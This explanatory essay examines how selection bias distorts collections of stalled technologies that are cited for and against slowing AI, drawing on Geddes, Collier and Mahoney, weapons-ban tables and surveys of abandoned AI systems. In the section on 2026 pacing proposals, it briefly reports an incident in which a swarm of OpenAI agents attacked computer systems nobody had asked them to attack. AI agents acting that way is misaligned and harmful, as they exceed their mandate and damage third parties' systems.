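# Selection Bias and Misleading Precedent in Case Studies of Stalled Technologies

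## The collections of stalled technologies and what they are used to argue

Arguments about whether AI development can be slowed often rely on historical precedent. Some technologies that looked valuable, such as human cloning and genetically modified crops in Europe, have spread slowly or hardly at all because people thought them dangerous or wrong. Others have spread despite bans and protests. Writers on AI have compiled lists of both kinds and drawn opposite conclusions from them. Some argue that societies often hold back very lucrative technologies, so slowing AI would not be unusual. Katja Grace (2022) stated this view most bluntly in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, writing that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Others argue that useful technologies always spread eventually, a view that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, defended in *The Coming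 Wave* (2023).

A *case collection* is a list of past technologies compiled to show that restraint works, or that it fails. Such lists are hard to evaluate because their strength as evidence depends mostly on what they leave out: how the compiler found the cases, how many other technologies met similar objections and went ahead, and whether each case happened as told.

### The basic terms

A *stall* is a period in which a technology advances or spreads much more slowly than it could have, whatever the cause. For example, penicillin stalled after Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928. By Grace's account, nobody made a serious attempt to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939.

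*Restraint* is a narrower term for a stall that results from a decision not to pursue a technology because of its risks, its harms or its moral standing. The near-absence of gene-edited children is an example, since the technique exists and China imprisoned the person who used it on babies. Nobody decided against penicillin, so its eleven-year delay is not evidence that people can refuse a technology. It may still be evidence that the profit motive is weaker than it looks, which is how Grace uses it.

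The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the technology without the restriction or opposition. For Germany's exit from nuclear power, it is the number of reactors that would still be running if the government had not ordered them shut.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity and the printing press will expect it to spread everywhere, while one who compares it to nuclear weapons may not.

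The *base rate* is the share of all comparable technologies that stalled. If 30 out of 200 comparable technologies stalled, the base rate is 15%.

*Selection bias* is error caused by studying cases that differ systematically from the full set of cases the conclusion is about. For example, a researcher who looks only at protests that came shortly before a cancellation will find that protest seems very effective.

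### Four collections that favour restraint

The case for restraint draws on four collections, all from 2022 and 2023. The first is Grace's list. The second is a set of case studies from AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines the set, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the cases. The third is a longlist by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who presented a sample of it in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The fourth is a set of protest movements compiled by Charlie Harrison, who was on a summer research project about existential risk.

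| Collection | Size | What qualifies a case | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Ten entries, several of them whole fields | Substantial economic value, with progress or uptake drastically slower than it could be, over safety or ethics | To show that slowing a technology is not a radical move |
| AI Impacts | Three investigated cases, 11 plausible ones, three of a looser kind | Someone could have expected to capture substantial value and held off because of harms to others | To learn when such concerns overcome large incentives |
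| Maas | About 160 candidates | A promising technology that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, for almost any reason | To learn when restraint is viable and how law could help |
| Harrison | Six case studies | Drivers and objections comparable to AI's, and a protest movement that may have mattered | To find out whether protest could restrain AI |

Grace's list is one step in a long essay criticising people worried about AI who, she thought, dismissed the idea of slowing it without much thought. Her entries vary greatly in size. One is "huge amounts of medical research", with the example of strep A vaccines: the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Others are nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), recreational drug development, and a group of genetic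 techniques, from modified food to early work on recombinant DNA, where the researchers organised their own moratorium.

She gives no method for finding the entries, and she would only "guess" at their economic value. She lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but remarks that maybe they just aren't useful, and she allows that she may have misunderstood the European data rules behind another entry. The tenth entry isn't really a case, since she says only that there are probably examples in disreputable fields and that an outsider can hardly tell which. In an eleventh line, she notes that many more could be added but that she had no time to review them. This is reasonable in an essay meant to open a question, but it makes ten a poor number to quote.

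AI Impacts took up the same idea more formally. Its researchers look for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This criterion is stricter than Grace's because it excludes a company that drops a product for fear of being sued. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work. They then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and why.

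By October 2023 AI Impacts had taken three candidates through all of this:

- Geoengineering, which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and where opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments that would have to come first.
- Nuclear power in some countries, at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. For COVID-19 alone the estimate is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

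Each range spans a factor of ten, which reflects how rough the estimates are. AI Impacts labels the 11 plausible cases as uninvestigated. They include airships, nanotechnology, the use of nuclear explosions in construction, and dietary restrictions "in most (all?) human cultures". The last three entries are listed separately as other failures to pursue an obvious gain, and include the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest in AI research fell. AI Impacts therefore does not vouch for 14 of the 17 cases on the page.

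Maas's collection is by far the largest and has the loosest rule for inclusion. His essay groups some of the delays by cause, and most of the causes have nothing to do with danger. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Buyers in the early 1900s came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones. Neural networks may have been delayed by decades because money and attention had gone to a rival approach. A second group consists of projects that governments or planners deliberately abandoned: weather control after the Vietnam War, radiological "death dust" weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

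By the definitions above, every entry on the longlist is a stall, and some unknown number are also cases of restraint. Maas calls the essay work in progress and says the exact reasons for the stalls are hard to determine. He finds that in some cases the people in charge thought the technology unworkable or too expensive. He attributes "a few cases" to genuine concern about risk, treaties, standing or public pressure. He also thinks the survey probably undercounts stalls, since technologies that were never built leave few records.

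Harrison's set is the smallest and the most deliberately chosen. Harrison rejected general-purpose technologies such as electricity as a reference class because lone tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a handful of very large companies build *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) amid rivalry between states. Harrison instead chose technologies with similar commercial and geopolitical drivers that drew similar objections: geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer) and genetically modified crops. For each, Harrison estimated how much protest had changed the odds of the outcome. The estimate for Europe's de facto moratorium on modified crops was 30 to 50 percentage points.

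Harrison states at the outset that each of these estimates is based on two to four hours of reading, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. Harrison also names several excluded cases, which the other compilers seldom do. The Boeing 2707 supersonic airliner was excluded because costs and technical trouble probably mattered more than protest. Harrison also excluded 61 automated decision systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, because what drove them looked too unlike what drives AI. But Harrison included only cases where protest might have been influential, so the set cannot show how often protest fails.

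The four collections are not independent of one another. To a fair extent they cover the same few technologies, so together they provide less evidence than they may seem to. Nuclear weapons are in all four, and geoengineering, nuclear power and modified crops are each in three. Grace's essay also refers readers to a page that might collect further examples, and Harrison thanks Maas for comments.

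There are opposing collections too, of technologies that spread despite resistance, and they have compilers with habits of their own.

### Why the question came back in 2026

When Grace and Maas wrote, hardly anyone at an AI company was asking for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, however, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want mechanisms ready for later and are not calling for a change of pace now.

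The letter contains no historical precedent. Its argument is that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this problem after the standard puzzle in which each party does better by defecting, although all would gain from cooperating.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then attempting global coordination. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He based his case on two recent events, AI's growing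 part in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In setting out the three steps, he cited one precedent, the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This precedent supports the use of outside evaluators but has no bearing on whether an industry can be slowed.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic is starting with 14 days, a period that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which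 is an analogy from nuclear engineering rather than a claim about nuclear history. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and the case collections are supposed to provide evidence on whether it is infeasible.

Critics doubted that the wait would achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that getting the risk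 very low takes many years of slowdown and, because the American lead is much shorter than that, probably an agreement with China.

### Three claims that a collection might support

People cite the collections for at least three different claims, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest claim these collections are used to support is that restraint is possible. Selection bias does not undermine this claim, because a single valuable technology that people refused refutes the statement that valuable technologies are never refused. A case can still fail if the story is wrong, the technology was worthless, or the work continued in another country.

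A list of successes cannot establish that restraint is common, because that is a claim about a base rate. Twenty genuine cases give a base rate of 50% if there were 40 comparable technologies, but 2% if there were 1,000. None of the four collections includes a count of the technologies that met serious objections and went ahead anyway. Grace concludes that deliberate slowing is "commonplace", which may be true, but her list can't show it. Verfassungsblog's essay makes a subtler claim about frequency, that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict, but it also lacks this count.

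The third claim, that restraint would work for AI, needs cases that resemble AI in relevant ways. The compilers are most cautious here. Maas lists features that seem to have helped past restraint and judges them absent or weaker for AI. They include a long wait for an uncertain payoff with no profitable products in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Harrison observes that universities, which ran the cancelled geoengineering experiments, are probably easier to embarrass than large corporations that have already invested money.

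What the third claim requires also depends on what "work" means. The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which scientists organised among themselves and later turned into research guidelines, is a fair precedent for a wait of 60 or 90 days among a few companies, but a poor one for the many years of international slowdown that Lifland wants. The length of the delay also matters when reading lists of failed resistance. Harrison grants that technologies with strong strategic advantages will almost certainly be built in the long run, but asks how long that is: "A year, a decade, or 300 years?" A technology that every country adopted within a century may still have been delayed for twenty years in some of them, and Amodei is asking for a delay of one or two years.

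## How cases get chosen and what that does to the count

People who compile a list of stalled technologies usually begin by looking for technologies that stalled. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome the study is supposed to explain. It is common in research on revolutions, wars and economic booms. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) tested three influential arguments that rested on cases chosen this way, each on a wider set of cases.

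If two countries grew fast and both had some feature, we still need to know whether slow-growing countries lacked it before we can say that the feature caused the growth. Similarly, ten technologies that stalled after scientists objected to them do not show that such objections work, because scientists may have objected just as strongly to a hundred others that went ahead.

### Three arguments tested on more cases

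The first argument was about why a few poor countries had industrialised so quickly. Scholars who studied this question usually chose Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had grown fast under governments that tightly controlled labour, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps economic growth. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under government control, or severe violence against workers), then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

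Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries it accounted for 7%, and growth was if anything slightly slower where repression was greater. Among countries at least as developed as South Korea, it accounted for 1%.

The East Asian result also shows how selection can happen indirectly. A specialist on the region does not choose countries for their growth rates, but East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Choosing by region therefore had much the same effect as choosing by growth.

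The second argument comes from Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, a study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In outline, Skocpol argued that a military threat from abroad pushes state officials into reforms, a powerful upper class resists them, the old regime splits, and peasants in self-governing villages take the chance to rebel. She looked at some countries that had no revolution, but did not use them to test whether foreign threats set the process off. Geddes found nine Latin American countries with the kind of upper class and villages that Skocpol described, then looked for wars they had lost in which they were invaded or gave up territory, a more serious threat than France faced in the late eighteenth century. Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any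 such defeat.

The last was Albert Hirschman's essay on inflation in Chile. Hirschman suggested that rival groups use inflation to fight over the national income without violence, and that they would eventually see that this was futile and bring it under control. His figures ended in 1961, just after inflation fell from 33% to 5% and then rose to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that the two low years were exceptional. She attributed them to the policies of a conservative president who won office with 31% of the vote.

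Geddes argued that evidence which had looked persuasive mostly disappeared once she added cases that nobody had picked for their outcome. She did not claim to have refuted Skocpol or the growth theorists. Her measures were crude, and she had not chosen the Latin American countries at random.

### Collier and Mahoney's reply

Two other political scientists, Collier and Mahoney (1996), agreed in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias is common and potentially serious, but found fault with each of the re-tests.

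Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past and explicitly excluded the Mexican and Bolivian revolutions, so Latin American cases could not test it. If revolutions there had different causes, Geddes would have got her result even if Skocpol was right about France, Russia and China.

On growth, they pointed out that looking only at fast-growing countries should have made repression seem less important, whereas Geddes found that it seemed more important. They illustrated the expected effect with invented cases in which the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause. When they kept only the cases with high outcomes, the slope fell to 0.18, because a case with little of the cause can reach the cut-off only if something else has pushed it up. They also noted that three of the seven East Asian countries appeared to be missing from her comparison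 of more developed countries, and that one could reasonably reclassify Chile and Argentina. They thought those changes would bring the two results much closer, and they called the outcome of this re-test ambiguous.

Hirschman fares best in Collier and Mahoney's reply to Geddes. Geddes quotes him but omits a sentence in which he grants that the opposite may be true and that "nothing is resolved". Collier and Mahoney add that an unlucky end date produces error but not bias, because it can mislead in either direction.

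The reply weakens Geddes's examples more than her principle. It also shows that choosing a comparison group involves a claim about causes. Someone who studies restraint in biology can legitimately make Skocpol's defence that the causes found there were never meant to apply to weapons or power stations. But if those causes operate only in biology, we can learn nothing about AI from them.

Most of this dispute is about causes. Claims about frequency are more vulnerable to selection bias, because leaving out failures raises the success rate whichever theory of growth or revolution is correct.

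### What a one-sided list can still do

Cases chosen by their outcome are still useful. Geddes herself calls such studies ideal for working out in detail how something comes about, and for finding possible causes that nobody had thought of. Unlike a count of 300 technologies, a close account of how one group of scientists halted their own experiments can show who spoke to whom, what they feared and what made them start again.

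Lists of stalled technologies can also show that a factor is not necessary for a stall. A researcher only needs to look at stalls to do this, because a single stall without the factor is enough. For example, Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, describe the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently as pre-emptive and successful. That case counts against the claim that governments ban a weapon only after seeing what it does in war. Similarly, lists of failed resistance can show that a factor is not sufficient. If a technology spread despite riots, riots are not enough to stop a technology.

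Collier and Mahoney warn that extreme outcomes often have an unusual combination of causes, and that a researcher who studies only such outcomes can easily discover those causes and then exaggerate how much they matter in general. Their example is Michael Porter's book on industrial competitiveness, which covered ten successful trading nations and concluded that each nation's problems were unique. Porter's choice of nations may have led him to that conclusion. Maas's longlist carries a similar risk, because its stories about sawmills and early electric cars may be poor guides to what usually decides whether a technology spreads.

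Studying a case more thoroughly does not overcome selection bias because, as Collier and Mahoney concluded, the case remains unrepresentative. AI Impacts' three full investigations are the most careful work in any of the pro-restraint collections, but as evidence about frequency they are no better than three cases listed without investigation.

### The inclusion ratio

The *inclusion ratio* is how many times likelier a stalled technology is to enter a collection than one that went ahead despite opposition. It links what a reader sees in a collection to what happened in the world:

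**apparent odds of a stall = true odds × inclusion ratio**

The odds of stalling are the number of technologies that stalled divided by the number that went ahead. Suppose a collector finds half of the technologies that stalled but only one in twenty of those that went ahead. The odds in the collection are then the true odds multiplied by 0.5/0.05, or 10.

Suppose 300 technologies have met serious opposition, of which 60 stalled and 240 went ahead. The base rate is 20% and the true odds are 60/240, or 0.25. All the numbers in this example are invented. A collector who believes in restraint includes half of the stalled technologies and 5% of the rest, which makes 30 stalls and 12 others. In this collection, 30 of 42 technologies stalled, or 71%. A second collector does the opposite and includes 5% of the stalled technologies and half of the rest, which makes 3 stalls and 120 others. In this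 collection, 3 of 123 stalled, or 2.4%. The two rates could differ this much even if both collectors described every case accurately.

The table shows what share of a collection would consist of stalls for three different base rates.

| Inclusion ratio | If 5% really stalled | If 20% really stalled | If 50% really stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 1/2 | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
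| 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 71% | 91% |

A collection in which about a third of the technologies stalled is compatible with all three base rates, given inclusion ratios of 10, 2 or 1/2. Readers can seldom tell which ratio applies, but they can work out how low it would have to be for a claim to hold. If 71% of a collection stalled, the claim that most opposed technologies stalled holds only if the inclusion ratio was below 2.5, which would mean the collector chose cases fairly even-handedly.

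Most of the pro-restraint collections contain only stalls. The formula gives no estimate for such a list, because the apparent odds are infinite whatever the true odds are.

In the example, combining lists from both camps cancels out the bias only because the two collectors have mirror-image habits and searched equally hard. Together, their collections contain 33 stalls among 165 entries, which matches the true rate of 20%. If the second collector had found a third as many cases, 1 stall and 40 others, the combined figure would be 31 of 83, or 37%.

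### How drama affects what gets in

The inclusion ratio results mostly from what collectors can remember and look up, and few of them choose it deliberately. A disaster, a protest march or a treaty has a date and produces photographs, inquiries and books. When investors gradually lose interest in a technology, or a regulator keeps asking for one more study, there may be little to find. So collectors will tend to miss the quiet stalls, and they will also miss many technologies that went ahead after a few people objected and nobody listened. This bias toward eventful cases can therefore raise or lower the apparent base rate, depending on whether the stalls or the failures of restraint were more eventful.

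Its effect on explanations is easier to predict. Suppose that 20 of the 60 stalls in the example involved a disaster, a mass protest or a treaty. The first collector finds all 20 of these dramatic stalls but only 10 of the 40 quiet ones. Dramatic stalls then make up two-thirds of the collection but one-third of all stalls, and a reader will naturally conclude that stopping a technology usually takes a catastrophe or a mass movement.

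Scharre and Lamberth's table of historical attempts to limit weapons may show the same effect. Only three of its 44 entries involve restraint without an explicit agreement. In one, Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found carrying it. In the other two, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and from neutron bombs. Scharre and Lamberth consider such tacit restraint rare. They may be right, but it would look rare even if it were common, because, unlike a treaty, it may leave no written record.

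A long run of similar cases also affects the reader. Collier and Mahoney quote Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who complained that a study of military deterrence described one failure after another for hundreds of pages: "The cumulative impression is overwhelming, and the mind tends to succumb." The deterrence researchers replied that they had only wanted to explain how the failures differed from one another. Grace's ten entries and Harrison's six are much shorter, but a list of vivid stories can have some of the same effect.

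### Lists of failed resistance

The opposing collections have the same fault in reverse. Suleyman wrote a book arguing that useful technologies spread, and Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* makes the same kind of argument more briefly. It opens with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who urged the Doge to act against the printing press in the early 1470s, then covers early fears about writing, newspapers, radio, television, the internet and smartphones. Its longest example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s until the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The article concludes that we can expect the economic backlash against AI to be noisy and "ultimately fruitless".

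Eight technologies, counting the textile machines, met opposition and all eight spread, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If 20% of opposed technologies stalled and the writer collected cases the way the second collector did, a list of eight would contain no stalls 82% of the time. Even if half of all opposed technologies stalled, such a list would contain none 47% of the time. A fair sample of eight would be more informative, because at the 20% rate it would contain no stalls only 17% of the time.

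The article's description of its subject introduces the selection. It says that similar warnings accompanied "every major breakthrough in communications technology", but a technology becomes a major breakthrough by spreading. If opponents had stopped a medium in its first decade, nobody would now call it a major breakthrough, and it could not appear on the list. As in Geddes's East Asian example, the category seems unrelated to the outcome but largely determines it.

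The eight cases also differ widely in how much opposition they involved. De Strata wrote a polemic, which the Doge ignored. The Luddites fought an armed campaign, though no more than a few thousand were ever active in an industry that employed up to a million people. Counting every recorded complaint as resistance adds many cases in which resistance failed. In the invented example, a looser definition that raised the total from 300 to 1,500 without adding any stalls would cut the base rate from 20% to 4%.

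The article is more careful than its title. It claims that there are very few examples of workers "entirely" blocking a technology "in the long run", which allows for partial or temporary success. Its explanation, that the Luddites lost because far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost their trade, can be tested on other cases. It also notes that the lawyers, doctors and writers whom AI threatens have much more political influence than textile workers had. Other appeals to history make a separate claim. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published by the Cato Institute in November, looks to the past for reassurance that technology improves lives, which could be true even if opponents had often stopped new technologies.

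### Fixing the population first

The remedy is to decide which technologies count before finding out what happened to them. Geddes describes identifying all the cases to which the claim should apply, then studying all of them or a random sample. For stalled technologies, the rule might be to include every technology whose dangers were the subject of a hearing in any national legislature between 1950 and 2000. This rule misses technologies that companies dropped before any politician noticed them, but it does not depend on what happened to each technology.

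A small random sample is more useful than a large collection of selected cases. With a base rate of 20%, a random sample of 50 technologies would usually give an estimate between about 9% and 31%. That range is wide, but it narrows as the sample grows. The first collector's estimate would stay at 71% however many cases were added, because the inclusion ratio would not change.

Collier and Mahoney are wary of random samples in studies of only a few cases, and suggest deliberately choosing cases whose outcomes vary as much as they do in the full set. This is sensible for studying causes, but it can't produce a base rate because the researcher must already know the mix of outcomes to choose the cases. They also suggest selecting on a suspected cause instead of on the outcome, which is more useful here. A researcher could take all the technologies that met fierce opposition from scientists, whatever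 happened next. The share that stalled would be a fair estimate of the stall rate for technologies that scientists fiercely opposed, a group that may include AI.

Deciding which failures of restraint to include is harder. Nobody stopped the stapler, but that isn't evidence that restraint fails. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose that researchers include a case where the outcome did not happen only if the outcome was possible. Someone who studies revolutions can therefore leave out the United States in 1900. For technologies, the rule means counting a failure of restraint only if a stall was a real prospect, for instance because a body with the power to block the technology considered doing so.

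Counting only technologies that could have been stopped can change the base rate considerably. If 100 of the 240 technologies that went ahead could never have been stopped, the comparable set falls from 300 to 200 and the base rate rises from 20% to 30%. The rule is also open to abuse, because a technology that succeeded tends to look unstoppable in hindsight, and someone who favours restraint could use this to discard cases where restraint failed. The judgement has to rest on what people knew at the time, and the best person to make it is a researcher who has not yet looked up the outcome. Whether a technology could have been stopped is also a matter of degree, so it would be wise to report the base rate under both a strict and a loose reading of the rule.

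### A partial model: the record of weapons bans

Scharre and Lamberth's table might be a model for a better collection, because it includes failures as well as successes. It lists 44 attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, with a verdict on each. The entries divide as follows.

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful or generally successful | 24 | Blinding lasers, biological weapons, weapons on the moon |
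| Mixed or partial success | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Limits on missile defences and on intermediate-range missiles |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on navies between the world wars |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine warfare, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

Leaving out the three unknowns, 24 of 41 attempts succeeded, or 59%. This figure is much more informative than a list of successes, but it is not a base rate for restraint, because nearly every entry is a case in which somebody got as far as making a rule. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception, and that states usually compete in military technology without limits. If for each of the 41 there were four more weapons that some government wanted to limit but that never got a rule, the success rate would be 24 out of 205, or 12%.

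The verdicts also depend on what counts as one case. Poison gas counts as a failure under the 1899 declaration, which did not prevent its use in the First World War, and as a success under the 1925 and 1993 agreements. Land mines are listed as a failure for 1980 and a success for 1997. The Outer Space Treaty counts as two successes, one for weapons of mass destruction in space and one for weapons on the moon. Some of the verdicts are also generous. The table lists the ban on cluster munitions as generally successful, although, according to the accompanying text, several countries outside the treaty, including Russia, have kept using them. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many of the successes concern weapons that were not very effective to begin with.

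The end date matters here, as it did for Chilean inflation. In 2022 the table listed the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals as a success. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that New START, the last treaty setting those limits, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight. Moving that entry to the collapsed group lowers the success rate from 59% to 56%.

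Wan and colleagues started with a fixed set of 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University. They found that nearly 40% of the treaties have no oversight of any kind, and that states reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Because the set is fixed, both findings are real rates with a known denominator. But the database contains only agreements that states reached, so it cannot show how often governments discussed a limit without agreeing to one.

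## Finding technologies that were abandoned quietly

Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it was because unbuilt technologies leave few records. People remember frightening new weapons and the treaties that failed to stop them, but mostly forget weapons that governments considered and never built. Some ideas have disappeared so completely that nobody today would think to ask what happened to them.

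Maas also thinks that people misread the motives in the cases they do find. When a state gives up a powerful technology because of its risks, later observers often assume that the technology could never have worked, and that otherwise the state would have raced to build it. If he is right, some cases of restraint are missing from the record and others are misclassified as technical failures.

### Whether more cases would mean more restraint

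A sceptic could accept that the record is incomplete but argue that most projects that end quietly may have been going badly, because the engineers couldn't make the thing work or it cost too much. People don't organise protests against machines that don't work, which would explain why these projects ended quietly. If so, searching the archives would make the list much longer without strengthening the case that people turn down valuable technologies.

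The technologies in Maas's own sample were abandoned for a mix of reasons. He attributes the American decision not to pursue several exotic weapons, including a cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet, to concerns about risk and to treaty commitments. He blames the end of the French hovertrain on conflicts of interest within the state elite. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both risk and cost, and it is hard to say whether a cheaper one would have gone ahead despite the risk.

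The motives behind the extra cases affect the rate of restraint more than the number of cases does. In the earlier invented example, 60 of 300 opposed technologies stalled. Suppose half of the 60 were cases of restraint, so the rate of stalls is 20% and the rate of restraint is 10%. If a researcher then finds 100 more abandoned technologies, and danger was the reason in only five, the rate of stalls rises to 160 of 400, or 40%, but the rate of restraint falls to 35 of 400, or about 9%. If danger was the reason in half of the new cases, the rate of restraint doubles to 20%.

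### Why organisations drop AI systems

Some of the most direct evidence on quiet abandonment comes from ordinary AI projects. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, compared systems whose abandonment became public with systems that organisations mostly dropped before anyone used them. They drew up six categories of reasons for abandoning a system from about 160 academic papers, news articles and industry reports, then applied the categories to both groups.

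The public cases came from a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the field that records the developer's response for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" and found 143 entries. They discarded 52, mainly because the entry did not concern an AI system or because the developer had only changed the system or had brought it back. In 85% of the remaining 91 cases, the system was already in use when the developer or user abandoned it.

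For the other group, Chappidi and Singh ran an anonymous survey of people who build, commission or oversee AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have stopped. The published totals combine both kinds, but the table below counts only the 12 abandoned systems. A system can have more than one reason for being abandoned.

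| Reason | Public cases (of 91) | Abandoned systems in the survey (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, critics and others | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development | 23 | 11 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, expertise or computing power | 4 | 6 |

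Ethical concerns played a part in 89% of the public cases but only a quarter of the survey cases. In all three survey cases that involved ethical concerns, the respondent also reported technical problems. This is what the sceptic would predict. Several respondents said that their organisation would probably return to the project if it had more time or staff, which also suggests that the obstacles were practical.

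The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because a database of controversies will naturally contain many ethical concerns. The survey is tiny, its respondents volunteered through channels such as LinkedIn and mailing lists, and many of the systems were too modest to alarm anyone, such as one that would have summarised notifications for software engineers. A low rate of ethical objections to such tools is weak evidence of how often people quietly drop dangerous ones.

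Some evidence also supports Maas's point about motives. Critics had faulted Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, for spreading misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew it, a spokesperson cited the cost of maintaining it. Someone collecting cases who had only that explanation would record Alpaca as too expensive. Later historians may not find even an official explanation for other systems, since most survey respondents said their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to build one.

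The five systems that went ahead are easy to overlook. In one, a respondent warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client wanted an AI product anyway. Nobody would normally record this as failed resistance, so a researcher who searches just for abandoned projects will correct only half of the problem.

### Cancelled government systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists the 61 cancelled or paused government systems that Harrison left out. The systems helped officials make decisions or replaced their judgement, for example by flagging suspected benefit fraud or predicting where crimes would happen. The researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news stories and government documents. They say the list may not be exhaustive, and it clearly favours public cases.

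Eighteen of the 61 cases are bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. Of the other 43 systems, governments stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a trial and only three during development. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, by contrast, at least nine of the 12 abandoned systems ended before deployment. Governments surely drop more than three systems during development, but journalists have little to report when the decision is made in a planning meeting.

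Even in these mostly public cases, the most common reason was doubt within government about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to 13.

Some of the 31 technologies had moral problems as well as poor prospects. Automated systems in Michigan and Australia wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money. A fraud detector that accuses innocent people is ineffective and harmful for the same reason, so anyone compiling cases who has to record one motive for abandoning it must choose arbitrarily.

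The list also can't show what share of the governments' automated systems these 61 represent, because most of the governments that Redden and colleagues studied publish no register of the systems they use.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

The record is much better for nuclear weapons. A serious programme needs special materials and large facilities, which foreign intelligence services look for, and political scientists have argued for decades about which states had programmes. Researchers can therefore check Maas's claim that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes he counts.

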